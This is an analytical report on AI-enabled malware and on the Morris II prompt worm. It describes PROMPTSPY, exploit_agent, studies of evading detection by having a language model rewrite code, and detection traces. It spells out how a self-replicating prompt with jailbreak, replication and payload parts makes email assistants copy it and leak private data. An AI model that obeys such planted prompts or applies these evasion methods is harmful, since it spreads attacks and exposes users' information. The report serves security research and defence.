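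PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that gives an attacker continuing access to a phone, does more with a model than any of these. It sends Gemini a goal and a text description of everything on the screen, and Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or swipe at a particular position. ESET found that the malware used this to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, which helps it stay running. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed that the goal comes from a separate part of the program and inferred that the developers intended the same mechanism to handle other tasks.

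A model is much more useful in PROMPTSPY than in PROMPTSTEAL. Android screens differ between manufacturers and versions, so a fixed list of positions to tap would often be wrong, but a model can work out the right position from the screen's description. This lets PROMPTSPY adapt its behaviour to the device, which is a small step towards a model that plans an attack, although the malware does not rewrite its own code.

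Much of what makes PROMPTSPY hard to remove doesn't involve AI. For example, it places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that the victim's taps have no effect. Its operators can also replace the Gemini key and their server's address while the malware is running. Google scanned its app store, Google Play, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY. People could still have installed it from elsewhere, but Google's analysis doesn't identify any victims.

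### From malware that calls a model to attackers who run agents

Google Threat Intelligence Group's two most recent reports are *From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026) and *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 2026). The main cases in both involve a different kind of attack, in which attackers run agents as tools, much as they might run a password cracker.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud servers and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used them to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weak points, fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without help. The campaign exposed thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

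This case is borderline for the table. The agents ran on a victim's servers and relied on a model throughout, but an intruder had set them up there to attack others from those servers. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents copied themselves to the next victim or changed their own code. Google also said it had not yet seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

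That changed, at least in part, within about two months. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which investigators found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement.

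The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operation was more than a laboratory exercise, though a note in a configuration file called it a "pilot". The same report gives a reason to be cautious about automated exploits in general. After official patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

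Exploit_agent uses a model to plan and write attacks. It stays on the attacker's server, where antivirus software on a victim's machine would not scan it, so it would gain little from rewriting its own code. This may be part of why self-rewriting malware has not become more common since PROMPTFLUX. An attacker who already has a capable agent can have it write a new tool for each target and keep the model, the key and the prompts on their own server.

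### How serious are these programs?

Tony Gee, a consultant at the British firm 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that Google's November 2025 discoveries were "pretty minor". He cited the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had pointed out that PROMPTFLUX contains no method for evading antivirus software and just prompts Gemini for one. Gee added that this "doesn't work" because Gemini has none either.

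This is a good objection to the "Thinking Robot" module, which requested evasion code, but a weaker one to the variant that requested a full rewrite every hour. Replacing a program's text can defeat a signature even if the model has no information about antivirus products. Virus writers showed this in the 1990s with engines that had no such information. However, there was no evidence that PROMPTFLUX's rewritten copies would keep working.

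David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, criticised the malware's dependence on somebody else's service. Google had already cancelled the keys, so new infections would achieve nothing, and he expected more keys to be cancelled in future. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its keys, which partly addresses his criticism, but only while they can find new ones.

Sancho also told O'Flaherty that all of the samples call Gemini to modify their source code, which is wrong for four of the five. For instance, PROMPTSTEAL uses Qwen to write commands, and FRUITSHELL calls no model. Google's wording made this mistake easy to make. In one of its key findings, Google named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and said that "these tools" generate scripts, disguise their own code and create functions on demand, without saying which tool does what.

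Kraemer saw little or no effect on defenders, partly because just over a third of the scanners on VirusTotal recognised PromptLock and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. These figures are less reassuring than he suggests, because most of the scanners missed PromptLock. However, a scanner on VirusTotal examines only the file, while a full security product on someone's computer can also react to what the program does.

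Google has conceded much of what the critics say. In its November 2025 report, it described the malware as "nascent" and marked two of the five families as experimental. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that it had not seen government-backed hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Yet Google opened the November report by saying that adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". That is true of PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, but a reader could easily think it also applies to PROMPTFLUX.

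The main disagreement is about how quickly such malware will mature. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, acknowledged in November 2025 that most of it was experimental but told O'Flaherty that it would not be long "before this is simply practical". A year later, his forecast looks right about attackers' use of agents but has so far not come true for self-rewriting malware. None of the later families in the table rewrites itself, and PROMPTFLUX remains the only example.

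There are commercial interests on both sides of this argument. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a post that accompanied the November findings, promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against these attacks. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, attributes a hype cycle partly to market demand for stories about the impact of AI. Unit 42 also reports his view that organisations don't yet need to redesign their defences, many of which his employer sells. Gee's best argument is that large companies still lose months of work because someone phoned a help desk and asked for a new password, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

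### What the security firms can and cannot see

In the broadest count, Unit 42 found only 12 of its 405 samples on computers running its parent company's security software. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests or files that researchers had submitted. SecurityWeek explains that some organisations inflate the total by repeatedly uploading the same known sample to test their own defences.

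The 12 belong to five malware families in three countries. The most common is FunkSec, ransomware that seems to have been written with a language model's help. Another is an ordinary malicious program inside a fake AI application. At most 12 cases on those computers therefore involved malware calling a model while running, and the true number is probably lower.

But the count leaves out machines that run other companies' security software or none. It also includes only files that someone has recognised as AI-related, so it could miss a program like HONESTCUE. Google's analysts judged that someone who read HONESTCUE's prompt to Gemini without context would be unlikely to see it as harmful.

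AI companies have different evidence, because they can look at the requests that reach their own models. Three of the eight programs in the table call Gemini, and Google is the source of most of the reports. Malware authors may prefer Gemini, or Google may be more likely to detect malware that calls its own model. ESET does not run Gemini but still discovered PROMPTSPY, which suggests that the second explanation is incomplete. Other providers also see only the requests sent to their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers attempts to misuse its model Claude that its team had identified and stopped.

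No AI provider sees the requests when attackers run a model themselves. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already breached, so that the model ran on the victim's servers and not through a commercial AI service. The group had earlier stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, so a long period without reports from the people who monitor AI services is not strong evidence that no attacks are happening.

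Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Some activity that appears to be hidden from the big providers may therefore be passing through a monitored service under someone else's name.

Stolen accounts create another blind spot, because the requests seem to come from a paying customer. Help Net Security reports that one botnet, a network of hijacked machines, used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before someone revoked them. In some other cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Theft on that scale attracts attention, but a hundred copies of a program that rewrote itself every hour would make only 2,400 calls a day, which could easily pass for normal use on a large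 company's account.

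## Does rewriting by a language model make malware harder to detect?

Rewriting makes malware harder to recognise from its file, sometimes much harder, but there is little evidence that it hides what the malware does. Security products check a program at several points, from when its file arrives to when it contacts another machine, and a rewrite affects the early checks far more than the later ones.

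### File hashes and signatures

The simplest check for malware uses a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. A scanner can compare a new file's hash with a list of hashes of known malware almost instantly. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Any rewrite therefore defeats this check, but a language model isn't needed because adding a blank line is enough.

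A signature is harder to evade because it can match a file when only one part stays the same. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* measured how much stays the same when a model writes one program many times. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 200 working versions of a data-stealing program in the scripting language Lua. For half of them, the researchers told the model only what the program should do. For the other half, they also gave it a record of earlier versions and told it to write something different. Each version had separate parts to find files, encrypt them and send them, and a fourth part that joined the other three.

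In the second half, each of the 100 encryption routines differed from every other in at least a quarter of its structure, but two short text signatures still matched them all. One signature was enough for every version of the sending part, and three were enough for any part in either half. The model had varied the ciphers but kept the file and function names that the parts used to call each other.

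This result offers defenders limited reassurance, because the researchers had specified how the parts should connect, including fixed names. An attacker who requested the whole program at once would not need those names, and the researchers expect signatures to be less effective in that case. They also chose their signatures after seeing all 100 versions, whereas a defender with only the first victim's copy has to guess what the next copy will share with it. The model wrote each version from a specification, so the experiment doesn't show what would stay the same when a model rewrites existing code.

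### Antivirus engines

Commercial antivirus engines combine many signatures with more general rules, so they are a more realistic test. *LLMalMorph* submitted its 618 rewritten variants to VirusTotal. In 449 cases, about 73%, fewer engines detected the variant than the original. The table gives the results for six of the ten original samples.

| Malware sample | Engines that detected the original | Average for the rewritten variants | Less-detected variants that still worked |
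|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Rewriting reduced detection the most for Exeinfector, a simple program, and had almost no effect on average for Conti, which is much more complex. For five of the six samples, at least half of the engines still detected the average variant. However, a company usually relies on one security product, so its protection depends on whether that particular product detects the file.

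Some rewrites of Exeinfector increased detection on a second scanning site, Hybrid Analysis, perhaps because the model had added a trick that the scanners already recognised.

The researchers also compared their variants with those from Malguise, a tool that alters compiled programs without a language model. Across four samples, 62% to 78% of VirusTotal's engines detected the Malguise variants, while an average of 63% to 72% detected the language model's. The language model's variants evaded more engines on three of the samples, by at most 6 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one variant per sample, which was meant to fool a particular classifier rather than antivirus engines. But it suggests that much of the drop in detection comes from changing the program at all, whether or not a language model makes the changes.

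A model doesn't have to be large to make malware harder to detect. In *SecRL-Prune* (2026), researchers compressed models by removing some of their parts. When one compressed model rewrote a single function in a malicious Python script, the number of VirusTotal engines that detected the script fell from 28 of 63 to 12. With another compressed model, it fell to 9. The test covered only three small scripts, so one function could make up a large part of a file. Results like this matter mainly for malware that carries its own model.

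### Classifiers that learn from code

Many products add a classifier, a program that learns from large collections of harmful and harmless files and gives each new file a score. The score might depend on how often each byte occurs, what text the file contains and which system functions it uses. No single feature has to match exactly, so a classifier can detect malware that was not in those collections. But the score can also depend on superficial features that a rewrite changes.

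In December 2024, Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* described an attack on the company's own classifier for malicious JavaScript. A language model rewrote each script in several steps. At each step, the program tried different kinds of rewriting and kept the version that the classifier scored as least malicious. It discarded any version whose behaviour had changed, according to a tool that simulates the different paths a script can take. The attack changed the classifier's verdict to harmless for 88% of the few hundred malicious scripts tested.

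In Unit 42's detailed example, rewriting lowered the classifier's score for a password-stealing script from almost 100% to less than 1%. Thirteen security vendors on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. The rewriting process had not used the other vendors' scanners, so the changes did more than exploit a quirk in one classifier.

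The 88% figure comes from a set-up that favours the attacker, who could consult the detector after every step. A criminal preparing malware might get similar feedback by buying the detector or training an imitation of it. A program that rewrites itself on a victim's machine, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to, would usually have no such feedback. It would have to use whatever the model returned without first testing whether the new version was harder to detect.

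*LLMalMorph* tested its variants on three classifiers without using their scores to guide the rewriting. Two had detected none of the ten original samples, so they could not be used to measure whether rewriting helped. The third, Malgraph, had detected four. Success against Malgraph depended heavily on the sample and the kind of rewriting. The best combination of the two evaded it 91% of the time, but 15 of the 24 combinations never did.

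Older tools for disguising code can also fool classifiers, but they leave recognisable patterns. Unit 42 found that a popular tool for disguising JavaScript made the code look far more random, while a language model's rewrites stayed close to the originals in randomness. This may be the model's clearest advantage over conventional tools, because a scanner can treat heavily scrambled code as suspicious in itself, but not code that looks as though a programmer wrote it.

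Models that represent code by its meaning mostly could not tell Claude's varied versions apart. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* presents this as a problem for defenders, but it could help detection, because a scanner could flag everything that such a model places close to the first known copy. Whether that would work depends on how many harmless programs the model also places close to that copy.

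### What retraining recovers

Defenders can train the classifier on rewritten malware. Unit 42 took real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, had a model create 10,000 rewritten versions, and added them to the training data. After retraining, the classifier's detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show how much retraining reduced the classifier's vulnerability to the rewriting attack. The later scripts came from criminals, most of whom were presumably not using a language model to defeat this classifier. To measure the reduction, the company would have to run the attack again on the retrained classifier and see how far the 88% falls.

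Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, points out that studies of retraining have often used the same attack to make both the training and test samples, so they can't show whether the retrained detector would withstand a different attack. Zainab and colleagues, whom Rullo cites, did examine this and found that retraining helped in some cases but did not protect consistently against varied attacks.

Retraining also needs malware samples, and defenders may have only a handful at the start of a new campaign. They can generate artificial variants, but someone must check that each one runs and is still malicious. Rullo's Phantomware avoids this check because it doesn't produce any programs. It creates artificial examples in the classifier's internal representation, as lists of numbers that a future variant might plausibly have. Rullo reports that this improved the detection of unseen variants from real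 malware families.

Neither method can anticipate every change. In an example from the same paper, ransomware that used to encrypt files directly switches to running its code inside another program's process. It still demands the same ransom, but a classifier trained on reworded copies of the old version may have had no training examples like the new one.

### Running the file in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a security product can run a suspect file and record what happens. According to *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), the record typically covers calls to system functions, network connections, and changes to files and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Rewriting can change how the code makes these calls, but it rarely removes the need for them.

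Neither *LLMalMorph* nor Unit 42 tested whether their rewritten malware could get past a behavioural detector, but both counted a variant as successful only if it behaved much like the original. *LLMalMorph* required a variant running in a sandbox to make at least 96% of the original's system calls in the same order. Unit 42 threw out any script that behaved differently. A detector that relied on behaviour would therefore have had almost as much evidence from the successful variants as from the originals.

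*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that detectors based on behavior last longer. A language model read sandbox reports and wrote detection rules based on what the malware did. As malware changed over time, these rules held up much better than methods based on file contents, with a practical rate of false alarms. The evidence is indirect because the study covered changes in malware generally, not rewriting by a language model. Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, a conventional classifier and a language model's direct reading of each report.

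Malware can try to recognise a sandbox and behave harmlessly until it reaches a real victim. This trick is much older than language models, and models were unreliable at it in Netskope's tests. Defenders can use models too. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* describes a framework in which a model writes rules that help a sandbox get past the malware's checks. The framework exposed behaviour that ordinary sandbox runs had missed.

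A sandbox may miss what malware does if the malware requests its harmful code from a language model at run time. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the code never arrives and there is nothing harmful to record. Even with a connection, a single run may not show everything the malware can do, because the model may return different code on another machine. An analyst can still see the attempt to reach the model and, in many cases, the request itself.

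### Behaviour on the victim's machine

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how security software that monitors running programs responds to new code. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows. The researchers collected real malicious scripts, wrote a step-by-step description of each in plain English, and had open-weight models write a new script from each description. They then ran the original and generated scripts and compared which rules for suspicious events each one triggered, using 198 rules from Sigma, a public collection.

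They compared 212 pairs of original and new scripts and scored each pair by its overlap, the number of rules that both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one triggered. If the original triggers six rules and the new script triggers five of those and no others, the overlap is 5/6, or 83%. The best model's median overlap was 84.5%, and in 48.4% of cases the two scripts triggered exactly the same rules. The text of the new scripts often differed considerably from that of the originals.

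So code can change a lot while its behaviour changes little. But the models had no instructions to avoid the rules, and the descriptions named the parts of the system that each step should use, which left little room for the behaviour to vary. Nearly half of the full test set was also single-line commands. The results suggest that rewording code doesn't hide its behaviour by accident. They don't show how well a model could find a harder-to-detect way to achieve the same thing if an attacker asked it to.

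Behavioural detection is also far from perfect. Legitimate backup software, for example, reads thousands of files, so a security product has to set a threshold above which such activity counts as suspicious. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but this means stealing or encrypting files more slowly, which gives defenders more time to notice other signs of the attack.

### Network traffic

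A network tool can't inspect the malware's code unless it intercepts the file, so rewriting the code has no direct effect on most of what the tool monitors.

A new version may format its messages differently, which can defeat a signature for network traffic just as new code defeats one for files. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, the 100 versions produced with instructions to vary used nine different combinations of methods for sending data. But all of them had to send the stolen files to an address that the operator supplied. If the address stays the same, a defender can block it for all the versions at once. If the operator keeps changing it, a sudden outflow of data may still stand out. The paper did not test this because it excluded behaviour from its measurements.

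### Short-lived signatures and hidden behaviour

People discussing AI malware often conflate the claim that rewriting shortens the time a signature stays useful with the claim that rewriting hides malicious behaviour.

The claim that frequent rewriting makes signatures less effective has good support. Suppose a security company needs a day to find a new version, write a signature and send it to customers. The signature works for six days if the malware changes once a week, but arrives too late to help if it changes every 12 hours. This assumes that each rewrite removes whatever the signature matched, which is often true of a narrow signature and less often true of one that targets something the malware can't easily change.

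The second claim has very little support. Dark Reading reported in a headline that BlackMamba evaded modern security software, but one demonstration is not a measurement across many samples and products. BlackMamba also never rewrote itself, so even if the headline is right, it is not evidence about rewriting.

Shortening the life of signatures would matter even if rewriting did not help malware evade behavioural tools. A scanner that recognises a file can stop it before it runs, while a behavioural tool has to wait for the program to do something. By then, ransomware may have encrypted some files, and a credential stealer may need only a few seconds to send a password. When signatures stop working sooner, defenders have to catch more malware after it has started running.

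### What the impossibility proofs show

Computer scientists proved long ago that perfect virus detection is impossible. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the basic argument. (He is not the Cohen who co-wrote the Morris II paper.) He treated a virus as a program that infects other programs, and the proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has built a perfect detector. Given any program, it always returns the right answer about whether that program is a virus.
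2. An attacker writes a new program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the new program itself.
3. If the detector returns "virus", the program does nothing. It therefore infects nothing and is not a virus, so the detector was wrong.
4. If the detector returns "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and the detector was wrong again.

The detector gives a wrong answer either way, so a perfect one can't exist. The problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve it correctly in every case.

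Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a self-changing virus are equivalent. His example was a virus that inserted random statements between its own instructions, so the idea of self-rewriting malware dates back to at least 1984. He argued that perfect detection by behaviour is also impossible, because whether a program's actions are legitimate can depend on its input. For instance, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer behavioural detection to signatures, and any case for doing so has to be based on experiments.

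In Cohen's proof, the attacker needs a different virus for each detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), by David Chess and Steve White, went further and showed that there can be a single virus that no program can detect without errors. In Spinellis's summary, the virus can evolve to contain a copy of the detection program. For any detector, some version of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts.

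Both results concern detectors that have to be right about every possible program. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis studied the more practical problem of determining whether a given file is a mutated copy of a particular known virus of limited length. This problem can be solved, but he proved that it is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for NP-complete problems that is both always correct and always fast, and the time the known methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

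His proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula with several true-or-false variables. Each new copy tests one more combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. With two variables there are four combinations, so the testing ends after four copies. If a file looks like the final copy and is marked "true", a scanner must work out whether any combination makes the formula true to determine whether the virus could have produced that file. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so a scanner that could identify this virus quickly and without error could also solve satisfiability quickly.

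Spinellis then explains that a real scanner could get around the difficulty by flagging every file with the structure of this virus and ignoring the mark. The scan would be fast, and although it would very occasionally flag a file that the virus could not have produced, hardly anyone would mind. The hard cases are also unlikely to arise, because with 50 variables, a virus that copied itself once a second would take about 36 million years to reach the copy in the proof.

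Cohen's contradictory program is no harder to deal with in practice. A scanner could flag any program that contains a copy of the scanner and uses it to test itself. The flagged program would then do nothing, so the flag would be a false alarm under the definition, but it would still have stopped the program from spreading.

None of these proofs depends on how the malware was written, so they apply to Cascade and Win95/Regswap as much as to PROMPTFLUX. Antivirus companies have worked within these limits from the start. The detection problem was already undecidable, and language models don't change that. They may make hard-to-detect variants easier to produce and more common, but only experiments can measure that effect.

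Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, describes defence as infeasible in large classes of systems. But in 1984 he had pointed out that a defender can detect any particular virus with a suitable method, and that an attacker who knows the method can get around it. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch most of them. Evans (2017) similarly writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

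The theory also limits the attacker. If no procedure can always determine whether two programs are equivalent, then self-rewriting malware can't always determine whether its new copy still does what the old one did. An antivirus company can tolerate a small error rate, but a single rewriting error can leave a copy unable to reproduce, which ends that line of copies.

### Traces of a call to a model

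Malware that calls a language model while it runs leaves evidence that older malware did not: an access key, the prompts and traffic to the model service.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used the first two of these to look for such malware. Keys from the major AI companies have recognisable formats, and SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search for them in a year's worth of files on VirusTotal. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. The researchers also searched for text structured like a prompt and used small language models to judge whether its purpose looked malicious.

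Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that most of the 7,000 samples were harmless programs whose developers had leaked their keys by leaving them in the file. Finding a key therefore helps narrow down a search but is a poor reason to block a program. A key that has already turned up in malware is much stronger evidence. It also makes an excellent signature, because the model can reword everything around the key but the key has to stay the same.

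The researchers searched for prompts and found MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell. SentinelOne says it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, so it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for security testing. Adding it to the eight programs that Google, ESET and Unit 42 reported brings the total to at least nine.

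Prompts are harder to match than keys because an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways, so the researchers had a model judge what each prompt meant. But an attacker could write text intended to mislead such a model, as FRUITSHELL's developers did. Encrypting the prompts would hide them from a search of files, but the program would have to decrypt them before sending them, just as a polymorphic virus has to unpack its body. A tool that examines memory could then find them.

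Network traffic is the weakest of the three traces in a company whose employees use AI services all day. A connection to a model service is little evidence of malware there unless it comes from an unexpected program or machine, such as a script on a server that has never used one. Older methods can also catch this kind of malware. Akamai, a security and cloud company, describes a file its analysts found while looking for new uses of language models in malware. VirusTotal's scanners had already marked the file as malicious, and it matched several existing signature rules.

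How many of these traces remain depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Access key | Traffic to an AI company | Prompts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an AI company, which the malware contacts directly | In the file or in memory | Yes | In the file or in memory | The company's record of requests |
| At an AI company, which the malware reaches through the attacker's server | On the attacker's server | Not from the victim's machine | Can stay on the attacker's server | Traffic to the attacker's server |
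| At an AI company, through a tool that the victim has installed | In the tool's own settings | Yes, under the victim's account | In the file or in memory | The tool's record of requests |
| On the victim's machine | None needed | No | In the file or in memory | A large model file and heavy use of the processor and memory |

Malware that runs a local model needs no API key and sends no traffic to a model service, so SentinelLABS's search for keys would find nothing, though its search for prompts could still work. But downloading a model of several gigabytes is much more conspicuous than sending a short request to a chatbot. A compressed model would attract less attention, but when Pianese and colleagues compressed their best model to 4 bits per parameter, the share of its scripts that triggered exactly the same rules as the originals fell from 48.4% to 35.9%.

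## How does a self-replicating prompt spread through AI assistants?

A self-replicating prompt spreads as ordinary text in emails between people whose AI assistants read their emails. An assistant stores an email containing the prompt, later retrieves it as context for a new email, and copies the prompt into that email. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the cycle can start again. Unlike self-rewriting malware, which is designed to look different in each copy, this kind of worm relies on the model to copy its text accurately.

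### From one mailbox to the next

The idea is older than Morris II. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) included a small demonstration in which a chat assistant read an email, requested the user's contacts and prepared a copy of the email for each contact. The researchers supplied the email and contacts and used mock email commands, so no emails were sent.

Cohen and colleagues built the whole cycle for Morris II. An attack on their email assistant works as follows:

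1. The attacker sends an email to someone who uses the assistant. The prompt sits inside otherwise harmless text.
2. The assistant adds the email to the store of past messages that it searches for context.
3. Later, the user has the assistant draft an email to somebody else. The assistant searches its store and retrieves the attacker's email along with several others.
4. The model receives all of these emails as one text and follows the attacker's instructions. Its draft contains a normal message, a copy of the prompt and private information from the other emails.
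5. The user sends the draft. The recipient's assistant stores it and is now infected too.

A self-replicating prompt has three parts. The first is a jailbreak, text that gets a model to follow instructions it should refuse or ignore. The second instructs the model to repeat the whole prompt in its output, and the third describes the harm it should do. Cohen and colleagues call a prompt self-replicating if a model given harmless text containing these three parts produces output that also contains them, along with the result of the harmful instruction. The harmless text around them can change. The output can then serve as the input for the next assistant.

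The attacker only has to be able to send an email, and doesn't need to know which model the assistant uses or how it searches its stored messages. The attack works only if the assistant accepts messages from outside, stores them automatically, exchanges messages with other assistants of the same kind, and uses stored messages when it writes. Cohen and colleagues argue that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace meet all four conditions.

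They call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the term means the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. In the version described above, a user still has to request a draft and send it.

The attacker also can't choose who receives the copies, because the prompt affects only what the draft contains and the user decides where to send it. Any private information in the draft goes to whoever the user was writing to, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam and propaganda, not collecting secrets.

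An earlier version of the research, which Schneier discussed in March 2024, also used a prompt embedded in an image to make the assistant forward the message to other people. With this method, the user doesn't have to request a draft, but it works only if the assistant is allowed to forward messages on its own.

### What the Enron experiment measured

Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on emails from the energy company Enron. They picked 20 employees at random and gave each one a separate store of 100 emails, half received and half sent, plus the infected email. They ran 1,000 trials of each of three tasks, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replied to an email, expanded a draft the employee had written, or wrote a new email from a subject line.

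The worm succeeded completely only if the assistant retrieved the infected email, copied the prompt exactly and revealed at least one piece of private information. With 20 emails of context, the combined success rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the infected email opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company, so the search was less likely to retrieve the infected email.

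The infected email's opening text strongly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the stored emails, the infected one was among them 77.1% of the time if it began with the paragraph about Enron, but 19.5% of the time if it began with congratulations. The algorithm that turns emails into lists of numbers also affected retrieval. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the stored emails, they included the infected one 57.1% of the time with Google's algorithm and 19.9% of the time with a smaller one.

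Even the best opening only slightly beat chance, since an assistant that picked 70% of its emails at random would include any particular email 70% of the time. In the main result, the assistant retrieved 20 emails from a store of 101, so a random choice would include the infected email about 20% of the time. If the mailbox held 10,000 emails, a random choice of 20 would include it once in 500 attempts. Real assistants don't choose at random, but the small mailboxes probably account for much of the worm's success.

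In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether searches would retrieve malicious text from 11 standard document collections, one of which contains 8.8 million documents. Natural queries never retrieved unoptimised malicious text, but when the team optimised a short piece of text to be retrieved for a particular query, the search found it almost every time. In one full attack, a single poisoned email caused a group of GPT-4o agents to leak secret login keys in over 80% of attempts.

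A large mailbox offers little protection against an attacker who can predict what the user will request. Spreading a worm is harder, because its text has to match what many different people write about, including people the attacker has never heard of. Chang and colleagues focused on retrieval, so their results don't show whether optimised text could keep spreading from one mailbox to the next.

Once an assistant has retrieved the prompt, it copies it fairly reliably. Cohen and colleagues simulated 50 chains of 20 employees each, and always placed the infected email directly in the model's context. The success rate stayed above 90% up to the 11th time the prompt passed from one employee to another. By the 20th time, it had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received.

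If a chain that loses the exact prompt never recovers it, a 90% success rate after 11 hops means that about 99% of the individual copies were exact. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, only 74% of rewrites preserved a program's behaviour, presumably because rewording code without breaking it is harder than repeating text. The experiment may underestimate how well the worm spreads, since a copy with a single changed character counted as a failure even though it might still work.

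The success rate also depended on the model. With ten emails of context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt and revealed private information almost 100% of the time throughout the chain, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64% by the 20th hop. The other two models tested were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have superseded all four, so these percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. A newer model might recognise the attack more often, but might also copy the prompt more accurately when it fails to.

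The stolen information was often wrong. In a separate test, the prompt requested only email addresses. When the model received 10 emails, 26% of the addresses it returned did not appear in the context, and with 100 emails, 37% did not. Gemini 1.5 Flash often guessed an address from a person's name. These errors would not slow the worm down, but someone who wanted the data would have to check it.

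### Would the worm keep spreading?

Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The outbreak dies out if R stays below 1. A 20% success rate per draft isn't enough to tell whether R would be above or below 1.

Suppose a user drafts 10 messages a day with the assistant, 30% of them go to people who use such an assistant and are not yet infected, and 20% contain a working copy of the worm. One infected mailbox then causes 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 new infections a day. The 20% comes from the experiment, but the other two figures are made up for illustration.

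R also depends on how long the infected email stays retrievable. If the assistant searches only the last day's mail, R is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. At that rate, R exceeds 1 and the outbreak grows if the email stays retrievable for more than about 40 hours (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 days).

People can also stop the worm by reading their drafts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the prompt and the private information are visible in the draft. Attackers can hide the prompt, but the private information would still be visible. The table shows how R changes if users catch and delete some of the infected drafts.

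| Infected drafts that users catch | R if the email is retrievable for 1 day | R for 7 days | R for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 4.2 | 18 |
| Half | 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.8 |

The figures for 30 days are too high, because people mostly write to the same contacts and the worm would soon run out of new ones to infect. But the table shows that careful users can't contain the worm if the email stays in the store for long enough. Even when they catch 90% of infected drafts, R is above 1 after 17 days.

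If a user who catches an infected draft also finds the original email and removes it from the store, the first catch ends the infection in that mailbox. If users catch half of the infected drafts, an average of one gets through before the first catch. That draft has a 30% chance of infecting someone new, so R can't exceed 0.3, however long the assistant keeps its mail. In this example, users would have to catch only about 23% of infected drafts to keep R below 1, but they would need to be able to tell which stored email caused the problem.

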